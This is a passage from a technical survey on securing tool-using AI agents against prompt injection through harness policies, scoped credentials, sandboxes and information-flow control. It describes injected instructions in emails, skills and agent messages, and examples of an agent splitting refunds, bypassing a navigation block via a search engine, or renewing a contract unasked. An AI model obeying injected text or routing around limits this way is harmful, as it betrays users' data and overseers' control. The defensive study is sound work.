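3. It inserts the actual arguments into the conditions of each rule. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none holds, the harness refuses the call.
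4. The harness runs an allowed call unchanged. If it refuses the call, it follows a fallback, which may end the run, ask a person to decide or return a message.
5. It adds the tool's result or the refusal to the history, and the model chooses its next step.

No language model takes part in the first four steps, so an injected instruction can influence which call the harness receives but not how the harness applies the rules to it.

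### A policy for the refund agent

Suppose the shop decides that the agent may issue refunds under £500, only on orders of the customer in the conversation, and may not write its own SQL. It also wants emails to go only to that customer. In a simplified notation, the policy is:

```
forbid run_sql
allow  read_order    when order in session.orders
allow  issue_refund  when order in session.orders
                      and amount > 0 and amount < 500
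allow  send_email    when recipient == session.email
otherwise deny
```

The harness must fill in `session.orders` and `session.email` from the customer's login. If it took them from the conversation, a customer could satisfy the rule by claiming somebody else's order. The condition `amount > 0` excludes negative refunds, but the shop must also check the unit, since a payment service that works in pence would treat the limit as £5. The last line already blocks `run_sql`, but the explicit ban still holds if a colleague later adds a rule that permits the tool, because the harness applies prohibitions first.

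*Agent Safety is a Box*, by the Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker, gives a similar example in the policy language Cedar. The policy permits a call to the tool `process_refund` if the request carries the user name `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500. A gateway outside the agent enforces the policy, and the agent's execution environment blocks every other network route. The example limits the refund amount but not whose order the agent can refund, so it covers only part of the shop's policy.

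Neither policy stops the agent from paying two refunds of £499 on the same order. Brooker gives "one refund per order" as another rule that a gateway could enforce, but enforcing it requires a record of earlier refunds. That record is hard to keep because two sessions may each check the order before either has paid. Also, if the payment service times out, the harness cannot determine whether the refund went through, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. They also note that one history-based system, Bounded Agents, relies on admitting actions one at a time. For the shop, the safest place to keep the count is probably the payment system, which records every refund regardless of which session requested it.

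### Progent

The shop's policy is fixed, which suits an agent with one job. A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and the May 2026 version of Progent uses a language model to write them. This policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for that task before the agent has read any outside material. It may propose an update to the rules after a tool call.

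In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. After the agent looks up the Slack account and finds that it is named `alice`, the policy model narrows the Slack rule to messages for that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction fools the policy model, the model will propose adding `send_email`.

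Progent separates the harmless updates from the dangerous ones with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Let $P(c)$ be the output of the check for call $c$, so that $P(c) = c$ if the policy lets the call through unchanged. The calls that a policy allows are

$$A(P) = \{c \mid P(c) = c\}$$

and Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

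$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Restricting Slack messages to one account passes this test. Adding `send_email` fails it, and so would raising the shop's refund limit from £500 to £700, because the new policy would allow a £600 refund that the old one forbids. Progent treats both changes as expansions and sends them to an approver, which can be a person, a set of rules, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. Between approved expansions, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

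They tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. With gpt-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as both agent and policy model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers chart success on ordinary tasks and report that it was maintained, with a marginal reduction for some agent models. They left out two attacks that only steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because its permissions allow both choices.

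In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects the policy model's judgement more than the formal guarantee, which protects the user only if somebody can refuse an expansion. Without updates to the initial policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Updates lowered the rate even under automatic approval, presumably because most of them narrowed the rules; only 6% were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, although Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness.

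Newer models may gain less in absolute terms because fewer attacks succeed to begin with. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the deterministic guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that text injected into tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver shows when an update does this, but it cannot determine whether the first policy was too permissive.

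Progent is comparatively easy to add to an existing agent. A developer can wrap the tools with a few lines of code, or use a ready-made component for LangChain or OpenAI's agent toolkit. An operator who cannot change the agent's code can redirect its model and tool connections to a Progent proxy, but tools built into the agent may then bypass Progent's checks. Generating and updating policies adds language model calls to each task, but a fixed policy, such as one for refunds, avoids them.

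### Permissions for plans, rules for events and rules for paths

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) attaches permissions to groups of tool calls instead of setting conditions on individual arguments. It builds on OAuth scopes, the named permissions a user grants when connecting an application to an online account. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to edit a calendar may include permission to read it. MiniScope arranges tool calls in a hierarchy by these inclusions, then uses an integer program, a form of mathematical optimisation, to select a set of permissions that covers the agent's plan with a low total penalty.

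The permission set that MiniScope selects is not necessarily the only minimal one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. For the refund agent, one plan might require full access to one customer's record and another might require the payment totals of all customers. Neither set contains the other, so the choice depends on the weights that the designer assigns, not on least privilege alone. MiniScope also cannot restrict an agent more precisely than the available scopes allow. If a payment service offers one scope for all refunds, the shop cannot use scopes to enforce its £500 limit.

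*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines rules that each have a triggering event, a condition and a response. In its example, an agent is asked to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the rule, and if Bob is not a family member, the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model examine the planned action. Using a language model makes the outcome probabilistic again, even if the trigger and condition are exact.

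AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots. These rates measure only prevented harm, so a rule that stopped every action would score perfectly. AgentSpec's checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model for the household agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly all the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed about 29% of the hazards.

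In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues present SEAgent, a framework that checks the path that led to a tool call. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every program regardless of its own settings. An operator labels each tool by what it operates on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. During a task, SEAgent records the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases as a graph. One of its rules denies a call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if an external tool with unfiltered output appears earlier on the path.

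Such rules can catch attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious search agent sends a smart-lock agent a request to unlock the front door. The smart-lock agent has permission to unlock it, but SEAgent blocks the call because the chain of calls starts with an untrusted agent.

The operator's work differs considerably between the four systems:

| System | What the permission or rule covers | What the operator changes |
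|---|---|---|
| Progent | A tool and its arguments | Wraps the tools, or redirects connections to a proxy |
| MiniScope | Groups of tool calls based on OAuth scopes | Routes calls through an intermediary that keeps the credentials |
| AgentSpec | An event and conditions on it | Adds a hook to the agent's decision steps and writes the conditions |
| SEAgent | A path of earlier calls and messages | Labels every tool, agent and database, and replaces the agent's memory |

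When no rule applies to a call, Progent refuses it, SEAgent allows it, and AgentSpec does not intervene. If the shop adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, Progent will block a useful operation until somebody notices, while SEAgent may allow a dangerous one.

Ji and colleagues report that none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with SEAgent, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. They tested performance on ordinary tasks with a different benchmark, API-Bank, which defines correctness as the share of tool calls and arguments that match the reference answer.

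| Tools needed for the task | Correctness without SEAgent | Correctness with SEAgent | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The eight-point drop on two-tool tasks cannot come from wrongly blocked calls, since there were none. A second test included SEAgent's memory component, which clears the agent's history after each exchange and restores only selected entries. Average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which Ji and colleagues call modest, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. The memory component changes the model's inputs far more than the rules do, and an operator could evaluate the two separately.

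SEAgent's security and usefulness figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not measure how much legitimate work it would block on AgentDojo, where an agent often has to act on material it has just read. For example, if the refund agent read complaints through an email tool, the shop would have to label that tool's output as external and unfiltered, and the rule quoted above would then deny every refund that followed. The shop would have to change the rule from "deny" to "ask", or write an exception for refunds that meet its other conditions.

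### Rewriting existing skills

Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions and, often, code. A skill can lead the agent to do more than the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill that tracks periods of concentrated work on the user's computer. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and parts of the user's command history.

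SkillScope edits the skill package before the agent uses it. It first maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code and the dependencies between them, then flags actions that do not fit the skill's stated purpose. Next, it generates user requests that the skill might serve and replays the skill without the flagged action. An action counts as excessive for a request if the request does not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Finally, SkillScope moves the actions confirmed as excessive off the skill's normal path and behind a condition, so that they remain available for requests that need them, such as when a user asks for the external report.

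SkillScope found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. In a separate test, rewriting the skills reduced the number of excessive actions during tasks by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task.

This method needs no change to the agent's harness, but the remaining 11% show that it is not a firm boundary. It can find only behaviour that is evident in the package or appears during a replay, and an updated skill needs a new inspection. The model may also fail to follow a condition placed in the written instructions. A call check in the harness would still be useful for the actions the shop most wants to prevent.

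### What a refusal should say

The evidence on error messages favoured refusals that give a reason and a permitted alternative, so that the model can change its plan. If a permission check returns only "error", the model may also mistake a blocked refund for a temporary fault in the payment service and repeat the call until it runs out of turns.

Progent's default refusal includes the reason, the advice "Please try other tools or arguments" and a copy of the user's original request. The copy may help after an injection because it repeats the real task at the end of the history. Shi and colleagues report that Progent improved task success under attack, but they used the same message template throughout, so they did not measure how much the message contributed. The closest measurement is still Tang and colleagues' test with blocked Git commands, but that test changed several things at once.

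Informative refusals also create risks. If the agent learns that refunds must stay below £500, it may propose £499 and then £121. If advised to try another tool, it may use `run_sql`. Such advice is safe only if the policy also covers the alternatives. A refusal can also leak information, since "that order belongs to another customer" confirms that the order exists.

For a refund of £620, the shop could return: "Refund not issued. Amounts of £500 or more need an employee. Do not split the amount. Offer to pass the case on." It could return "No such order for this customer" both for an unknown order and for another customer's order. The harness can also count refusals and hand the conversation to a person after the third, which limits repeated attempts even if the model ignores the wording.

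### How false denials add up

A false denial is a refusal of a call that the task legitimately needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these alongside prevented attacks, and a rate per call can be misleading because a task contains many calls. If a check wrongly refuses each call with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the probability that a task with $n$ legitimate calls meets at least one false denial is

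$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and 20 calls, this gives

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

so about 18% of tasks meet at least one false denial. With 100 calls, the figure is 63%. To keep it below 5% for tasks of 20 calls, the check may wrongly refuse only about one call in 390.

An agent can sometimes complete its task despite a false denial by finding another permitted way. If it does so three times out of four, the share of 20-call tasks that fail because of false denials drops from 18% to about 5%. A clear refusal can therefore make up for some of a check's inaccuracy, provided that a permitted alternative exists.

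In practice, errors are rarely independent. Both of SEAgent's false positives on API-Bank involved the same Wikipedia tool, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered. They suggest that labelling it as trusted would have prevented both. When errors cluster, false denials affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but an affected task may be refused on every attempt. Clustered errors are also easier to fix, since correcting one label or rule removes many of them.

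### Where call checks fall short

Call checks work best when each tool has one clear effect and its arguments describe that effect. `issue_refund` meets this standard, but a general shell doesn't. In the toolkit that *Authority Is Not a String* uses, the tools for reading, writing and editing files each take a path, which a rule can compare with a list of permitted folders. The shell tool takes a single string, which may contain any command or a whole program. AgentSpec offers a condition that detects destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but a short Python script can delete the same files without using `rm`. Even a list of harmless commands needs care, because `find`, normally a search program, deletes files when given the `-delete` option. `run_sql` raises the same problem, so the shop's policy bans it instead of inspecting each query. If an agent needs a shell, the sandbox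 and the credentials limit it more firmly than call checks do.

When an agent operates a browser or desktop, its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given position may open a menu or pay an invoice. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle because these calls don't show what action they perform. Their example is an agent asked to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The policy should let the agent write in that issue's comment box and do nothing else in the user's account, but rules about screen positions can't express this reliably.

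One remedy is to check the web requests that the agent's clicks produce. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that does this using information from the website's developers. A request to post a comment identifies the issue and contains the comment's text, whatever sequence of clicks produced it. Somebody must describe what each site's requests mean, which limits how quickly an operator can extend the approach to new sites.

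Even a well-described tool can have effects that its arguments don't show. An approved address may be a mailing list that forwards messages to hundreds of people, and a harmless-looking call to an outside service may start further operations there. Zhou and Zhang also describe a gap between checking a resource and using it. A file name may point to a permitted file when the harness checks it and to another file when the tool opens it. The check then has to happen where the tool opens the file, or the harness has to confirm that the tool opened the approved file.

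These checks do not cover the agent's written reply, because it is not a tool call. If `read_order` returned another customer's address, the refund agent could disclose it in the conversation without calling `send_email`. The shop's restriction on `read_order` therefore does more to prevent this leak than its restriction on email.

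## Limiting credentials, network access and the execution environment

Checking a tool call in the harness works only if the call shows what it will do, and shell commands and mouse clicks often don't. Controls beneath the harness limit which account a tool logs in with, which files and processes it can reach, and which network addresses it can contact. They don't depend on how the model behaves, and most leave the tool schema unchanged.

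### A separate identity for the agent

Suppose the developer of the refund agent gave it the payment system's administrator key, which the accounts department also uses for a nightly export. The agent can then refund any order for any amount, and the payment system logs the agent's refunds under "admin", along with everything else done with that key.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against long-lived or shared credentials. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, even when the agent works on an employee's behalf. The identity specifies the agent's software, the running program that does the work, the task, and often the client program and session. This lets a service check which agent sent a request, for whom and for what purpose.

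An agent's permissions should depend on its task as well as its identity. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to renew a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting credentials to what the task requires and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

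### From an administrator key to a scoped token

OpenAI describes a two-stage arrangement. Each task gets a task token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and action. For the broken kettle, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The customer logs in. The shop's authorisation server, which issues credentials, creates a task token that names the agent, the customer and the customer's orders.
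2. The model proposes `issue_refund` with order 10442 and £38, exactly as it did before the retrofit.
3. The tool's code sends the task token to the authorisation server and requests a credential for this refund. The server checks that the order belongs to the customer and that nobody has suspended the agent.
4. The server returns a scoped token, which permits one kind of operation on one order.
5. The payment system compares the request with the token, pays the refund and logs the agent, the customer and the task.
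6. The harness gives the model the usual result. The model never receives either token.

| | Administrator key | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The agent and the accounts export | This agent, during this task |
| Operations | All | Create a refund |
| Orders | All | 10442 |
| Amount | No limit | Up to the £38 paid |
| Lifetime | Until somebody replaces the key | Five minutes |
| Name in the log | "admin" | Agent, customer and task |

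In the agent's code, only the body of the tool function changes:

```
# before
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    return payments.refund(order, amount, key=ADMIN_KEY)

# after
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    token = auth.exchange(session.task_token, "refund", order)
    return payments.refund(order, amount, key=token)
```

The tool's name, arguments and description don't change, and neither do the prompt, loop or model. Most of the work is outside the agent, because the shop has to run the authorisation server and the payment system has to enforce the token's limits, or limits such as a maximum amount will have no effect.

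OpenAI's guide offers a measure of the improvement, the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The scoped token reduces this from a refund on every order in the system, which the administrator key allows, to a £38 refund, provided that the payment system accepts each token only once.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage if one is stolen, but they can interrupt long tasks, so the harness needs a way to renew them without involving the model. Refusing to issue new tokens doesn't cancel the old ones, which work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Withdrawing access during a task therefore needs its own procedure.

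### Brokers that keep the secret

Many existing services cannot check a token that is limited to a single order. If the payment system is one of them, the shop can put a credential broker in front of it. The broker keeps the administrator key, receives the order, the amount and the task token from the tool, checks them, and makes the payment itself. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the approved operation.

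Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a credential broker used in the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Git program in the agent's sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, for example whether the agent is sending code to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Programs in the sandbox cannot leak the real token because it never enters the sandbox. The agent can still use ordinary Git commands.

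A broker protects the payment system only if the agent has no other way in. The shop has to remove the key from the agent's environment and then replace the key, because copies of the old one may survive in logs or configuration files. It should also block direct connections from the agent to the payment system. Brooker notes that cloud services usually assume clients are malicious and strictly limit their access, so much of this work is already done. A shop's internal database may have no such protection, because its designers expected only trusted programs to connect.

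### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The shop may get some tools from suppliers through tool servers, which are programs that offer tools using the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026 revision) specifies how a client, such as the agent's harness, gets permission to use a tool server over the web. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password.

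The client first contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to its authorisation server. It should also name the scopes that the request requires. The client then obtains a token, usually after the user consents in a browser, and attaches it to every later request. When requesting the token, the client must specify which tool server it is for, and a tool server must reject tokens issued for any other. A supplier that receives a token for its delivery tool therefore cannot use it on the payment tool.

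If a later request needs more permissions, the server should return an error that lists all the missing scopes. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both the missing scopes and those it requested before, so the agent's permissions can grow during a session. A client acting on its own behalf may instead give up immediately, which would be the safer setting for the refund agent.

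The protocol leaves most of the decisions about authority to others:

- **Whether to use the rules at all.** Authorisation is optional. Tool servers that run on the same machine and exchange text with the client directly should take their credentials from the environment instead. A local payment tool that reads an administrator key from an environment variable complies with the protocol.
- **What a scope means.** Zhou and Zhang call the protocol's scopes coarse-grained. A scope named `refunds:write` may cover every order and every amount. A tool server may work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call, so the shop could demand an extra one for refunds above £50, but it would have to write that logic itself.
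- **Who receives permission.** The authorisation server's internal workings are outside the specification.
- **What happens behind the tool server.** The token covers access to the tool server, which needs another credential for the payment system.

The last gap matters because a typical deployment may span several systems, services and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The protocol secures one of the connections between them, and the shop has to examine the others separately.

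### Confining tool servers

Tool servers that run locally often have all the privileges of the user who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to confine such servers without changing their code. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making network connections. When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as access to one folder and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment where it can reach only the permitted files, settings and addresses.

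Writing a manifest by hand for every server would slow a retrofit, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate them from the code and documentation of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. The percentages they report correspond to only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, because 74% of the developers did not reply and some discussions were still open.

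In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. Accuracy per server, which is more useful to an operator, was lower, with 28 manifests matching exactly and 20 containing at least one error. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which would stop legitimate functions because AgentBound blocks everything that a manifest omits. The other 6 would grant unnecessary permissions.

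The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, depending on the server and operating system. After that, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Linux. Both delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

In one security test of AgentBound, a server tried to steal a private key. When only network access was blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere. When access to the file was also blocked, the server could not read the key. AgentBound also stopped servers that contacted unapproved addresses. It did not stop an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use, or a misleading tool description that led the model to redirect a payment through another permitted tool.

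Network lists share this weakness. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a security benchmark for such systems, found that per-call permissions cannot catch sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. A network list that lets the refund agent contact the email service cannot stop it from including another customer's address in an email.

### Checking a browser's requests

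Blocking addresses is too crude for an agent that works in a browser, since reading an issue on GitLab and deleting a project involve the same site. ceLLMate (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) can tell such actions apart because it checks web requests instead of clicks. Its developers built it as a Chrome extension, so it works with different agents and requires no change to their code. In an early experiment, they put rules on the agent's own tools instead and barred it from navigating directly to a site, but it reached the site through a search engine.

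ceLLMate needs an agent sitemap, a list that matches a website's requests to actions such as "add a comment". A language model selects the policies for the user's task, the user approves them, and they stay fixed until the user changes them. The extension refuses requests to unrelated sites. It can also count requests, so that a limit of $50 per purchase does not allow two purchases of $49.

The three models that Meng and colleagues tested selected exactly the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time, although there were only 32 such tasks. Some errors would have blocked legitimate work. For example, when the task was to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, one model allowed creating the board but not renaming it.

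To simulate an agent under an attacker's full control, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12 under a policy that permitted reading and writing issues. Every attack required an action outside that policy, so the result shows that ceLLMate enforced the policy, but not that the policy prevents every harm. An attacker could still post harmful text in a permitted comment.

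A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory. Coverage is a larger obstacle for a retrofit than the added time and memory, since every site needs its own sitemap and ceLLMate does not check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

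AgentBound and ceLLMate add modest delays, but neither evaluation measured how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes under the control. The effect of missing permissions on task completion therefore remains unknown.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents best show what happens when a developer adds a sandbox to a product already in use. Claude Code, Cursor and Zed all run shell commands on the user's computer, and each got a sandbox after its first release.

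| Product | What the sandbox covers | When it is active | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands and the programs they start | After the user switches it on | Approved domains; the user decides about new ones |
| Cursor 2.0 | Shell commands | When the "Run in Sandbox" setting is on | None |
| Zed | Terminal and web-fetching tools | By default | None, unless the user grants temporary access |

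All three companies wanted to interrupt users less often. A user who has to approve many commands in a row may stop reading them. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* adds that users had approved overly broad commands, and that the company preferred a sandbox to a very detailed list of permitted commands. Cursor released the feature to individual subscribers first and postponed it for team and enterprise customers.

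Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows*, 2026). Neither figure comes from an independent test, and the two companies may have counted different things. A large reduction is expected because the sandbox is designed to let commands run without a prompt. The figures show that users saved time, but they do not measure how many attacks the sandboxes stopped or how many tasks succeeded.

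*Sandboxing*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, explains that if the sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation that needs commands to always run in the sandbox has to change this setting. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder but can read almost the entire computer, so keeping private files from leaving depends on the network restrictions. The network proxy checks the name of the requested site but not the encrypted content, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` may let data out. Claude Code's own file-editing tools run outside the sandbox, under the ordinary permission rules.

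Sandboxing breaks some tasks. Anthropic says that Docker, which runs software in containers, and Watchman, which detects changes to files, do not work inside the sandbox. Other programs need permission to write outside the project folder. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported failed address lookups, problems with a search tool, and sandboxes that would not start on some Linux and macOS systems. These reports do not show how common the problems were.

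Developers let users make exceptions when a sandbox blocks useful work. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may propose running it outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has disabled that option, and the user must approve. In Zed, the agent can request temporary access if it gives a reason, but it can never request permission to write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps its records. These exceptions bring back the human approval that the sandbox was meant to reduce. Sandboxes have also failed in practice, so an organisation still needs to limit the agent's credentials.

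### Obstacles in a running system

Other programs often depend on the same credentials as the agent. If the shop restricts the administrator key's permissions, the accounts department's export stops working. It is safer to create a new account for the agent, move the agent to it, check the log for other programs that still use the old key, and then replace that key. The banks that recently added limits to their agents faced a similar task on a larger scale.

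A tool server can hide the fact that agents share an account. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that a tool server holds the credentials for the systems behind it, and that those systems receive requests only from the server. If the refund agent and a marketing agent use the same server and database account, the database cannot tell them apart, so a stricter database rule would apply to both. The shop needs either a separate account for each agent or a tool server that checks the caller's identity.

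Undocumented dependencies cause a different kind of failure. If `issue_refund` contacts a fraud-detection service that nobody listed, the first refund after the shop restricts network access will fail. Reading the code helps, but an automated reading can miss some dependencies, as AgentBound's missing permissions show. Anthropic recommends starting with minimal permissions and reviewing the blocked attempts. That suits a programmer who can grant an exception immediately, but on a refund desk each blocked attempt may leave a customer waiting. The shop would do better to record the agent's connections for a period that includes a month-end before it blocks anything.

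The existing logs may not help with this, because an agent that uses an employee's login appears in them as that employee. OpenAI recommends recording the details needed to reconstruct an action: who started the task, which agent carried it out, what it did, which approvals and policy decisions applied, and what changed as a result. The shop can add the agent's identity to its logs before it restricts anything. It can then see which permissions the agent actually uses and base the first scoped tokens on them.

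## Tracking where data comes from and where it may go

Rules that check one call at a time can allow two tool calls that together disclose a secret. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, saw this happen with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks a coding agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an outside service, so the second call makes the key public, even though the user wanted both actions and neither call looks wrong on its own.

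The general remedy for this problem is information-flow control, which restricts where labelled data may go.

### The copied configuration file

Adam and colleagues at Brown University use a program that analyses each tool's source code and lists its effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The tool's developer then wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox. Before each call, a policy engine in the user's program compares the tool's effects with the current policy and sends the sandbox fresh rules. The source-code analysis also confirms that the developer has wrapped every operation and that nothing alters the rules on their way to the sandbox.

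When the copied file contains a key, the engine can cut off network access for the publishing call, or it can hide only that file so that the rest of the project still reaches GitHub. If the file contains harmless debugging settings, the agent publishes everything.

The researchers replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Their prototype made the right decision in all six cases. A sandbox with one fixed policy for the whole tool server was right in three, but it allowed the key to leak. The code analysis alone was right in five, but it blocked legitimate file writes because it could not predict which folder a call would write to.

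The test shows that the system can enforce a suitable policy, but not that it can find one, because Adam and colleagues supplied the policies themselves, including the information that the file held a key. Retrofitting their method does not require changes to the agent's planning loop, but it does require changes to the code of every tool that needs a sandbox. The prototype handles only tool servers written in Rust. If a supplier runs the server, the operator also needs proof that the server is running the code that the program analysed.

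### Labels on the refund agent

Information-flow control labels data with where it came from and where it may go. Suppose the shop wants `send_email` to use only the address in the customer's account record, which `read_order` returns with the order. A message about a broken kettle ends with a request to send the confirmation, with all order details, to a different address. The harness would handle this request in three steps.

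Each value gets a label when it enters the system. The label records whether the value's source is trusted and who may read the value.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the customer's message | Untrusted | Customer, shop |
| Address in the account record | Trusted | Customer, shop |
| Order details | Trusted | Customer, shop |
| Internal note about suspected fraud | Trusted | Shop |

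**Carry the labels through every operation.** A value made from two others is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result. If $I$ is the source label and $R$ the set of permitted readers, the rule is

$$(I_1, R_1) \sqcup (I_2, R_2) = (I_1 \vee I_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

where $I_1 \vee I_2$ is "untrusted" unless both sources are trusted. An email that combines the order details with the fraud note is therefore for the shop only.

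**The harness checks labels where data leaves.** Before `send_email` runs, it checks that each recipient's address is trusted and that each recipient is allowed to read the text. The first condition rejects the address from the message. The second stops the fraud note from reaching the customer. It also stops this customer's order details from reaching another customer, even though that customer's address comes from an equally trusted record. It would have blocked the configuration file too, because a copy keeps the original's label.

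The shop's existing call rule, `recipient == session.email`, protects the recipient field just as well as labels do, with less overhead. Labels are more useful for the text of the email, which a rule on arguments cannot assess, and for tasks where the permitted value becomes known only while the agent is working.

### What happens when a model reads the data

Ordinary code can carry labels precisely, but a language model can't. If the model has read both the account record and the message, the harness cannot tell which one supplied an address in the model's next call. To be safe, the harness has to assume that everything the model writes carries the combined label of everything it has read. After one untrusted message, even the correct address counts as untrusted if the model writes it, so the harness blocks every email.

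Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how much this assumption hurts an agent's performance on AgentDojo. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, and programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used GPT-4o to test an ordinary agent without label checks, the same agent with them, and their own design, FIDES. The table gives task success rates without attacks.

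| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The ordinary agent's success rate fell by half when the researchers added label checks. This did not happen on travel tasks, because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as no confidential information left.

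By Costa and colleagues' own count, the checks reduced successful injections against the ordinary agent from 152 to zero. AgentDojo's programs still recorded 20 successes against the ordinary agent with checks and 3 against FIDES. The researchers excluded these after inspection because either the harness had blocked the call or their policies allowed the effect.

### FIDES

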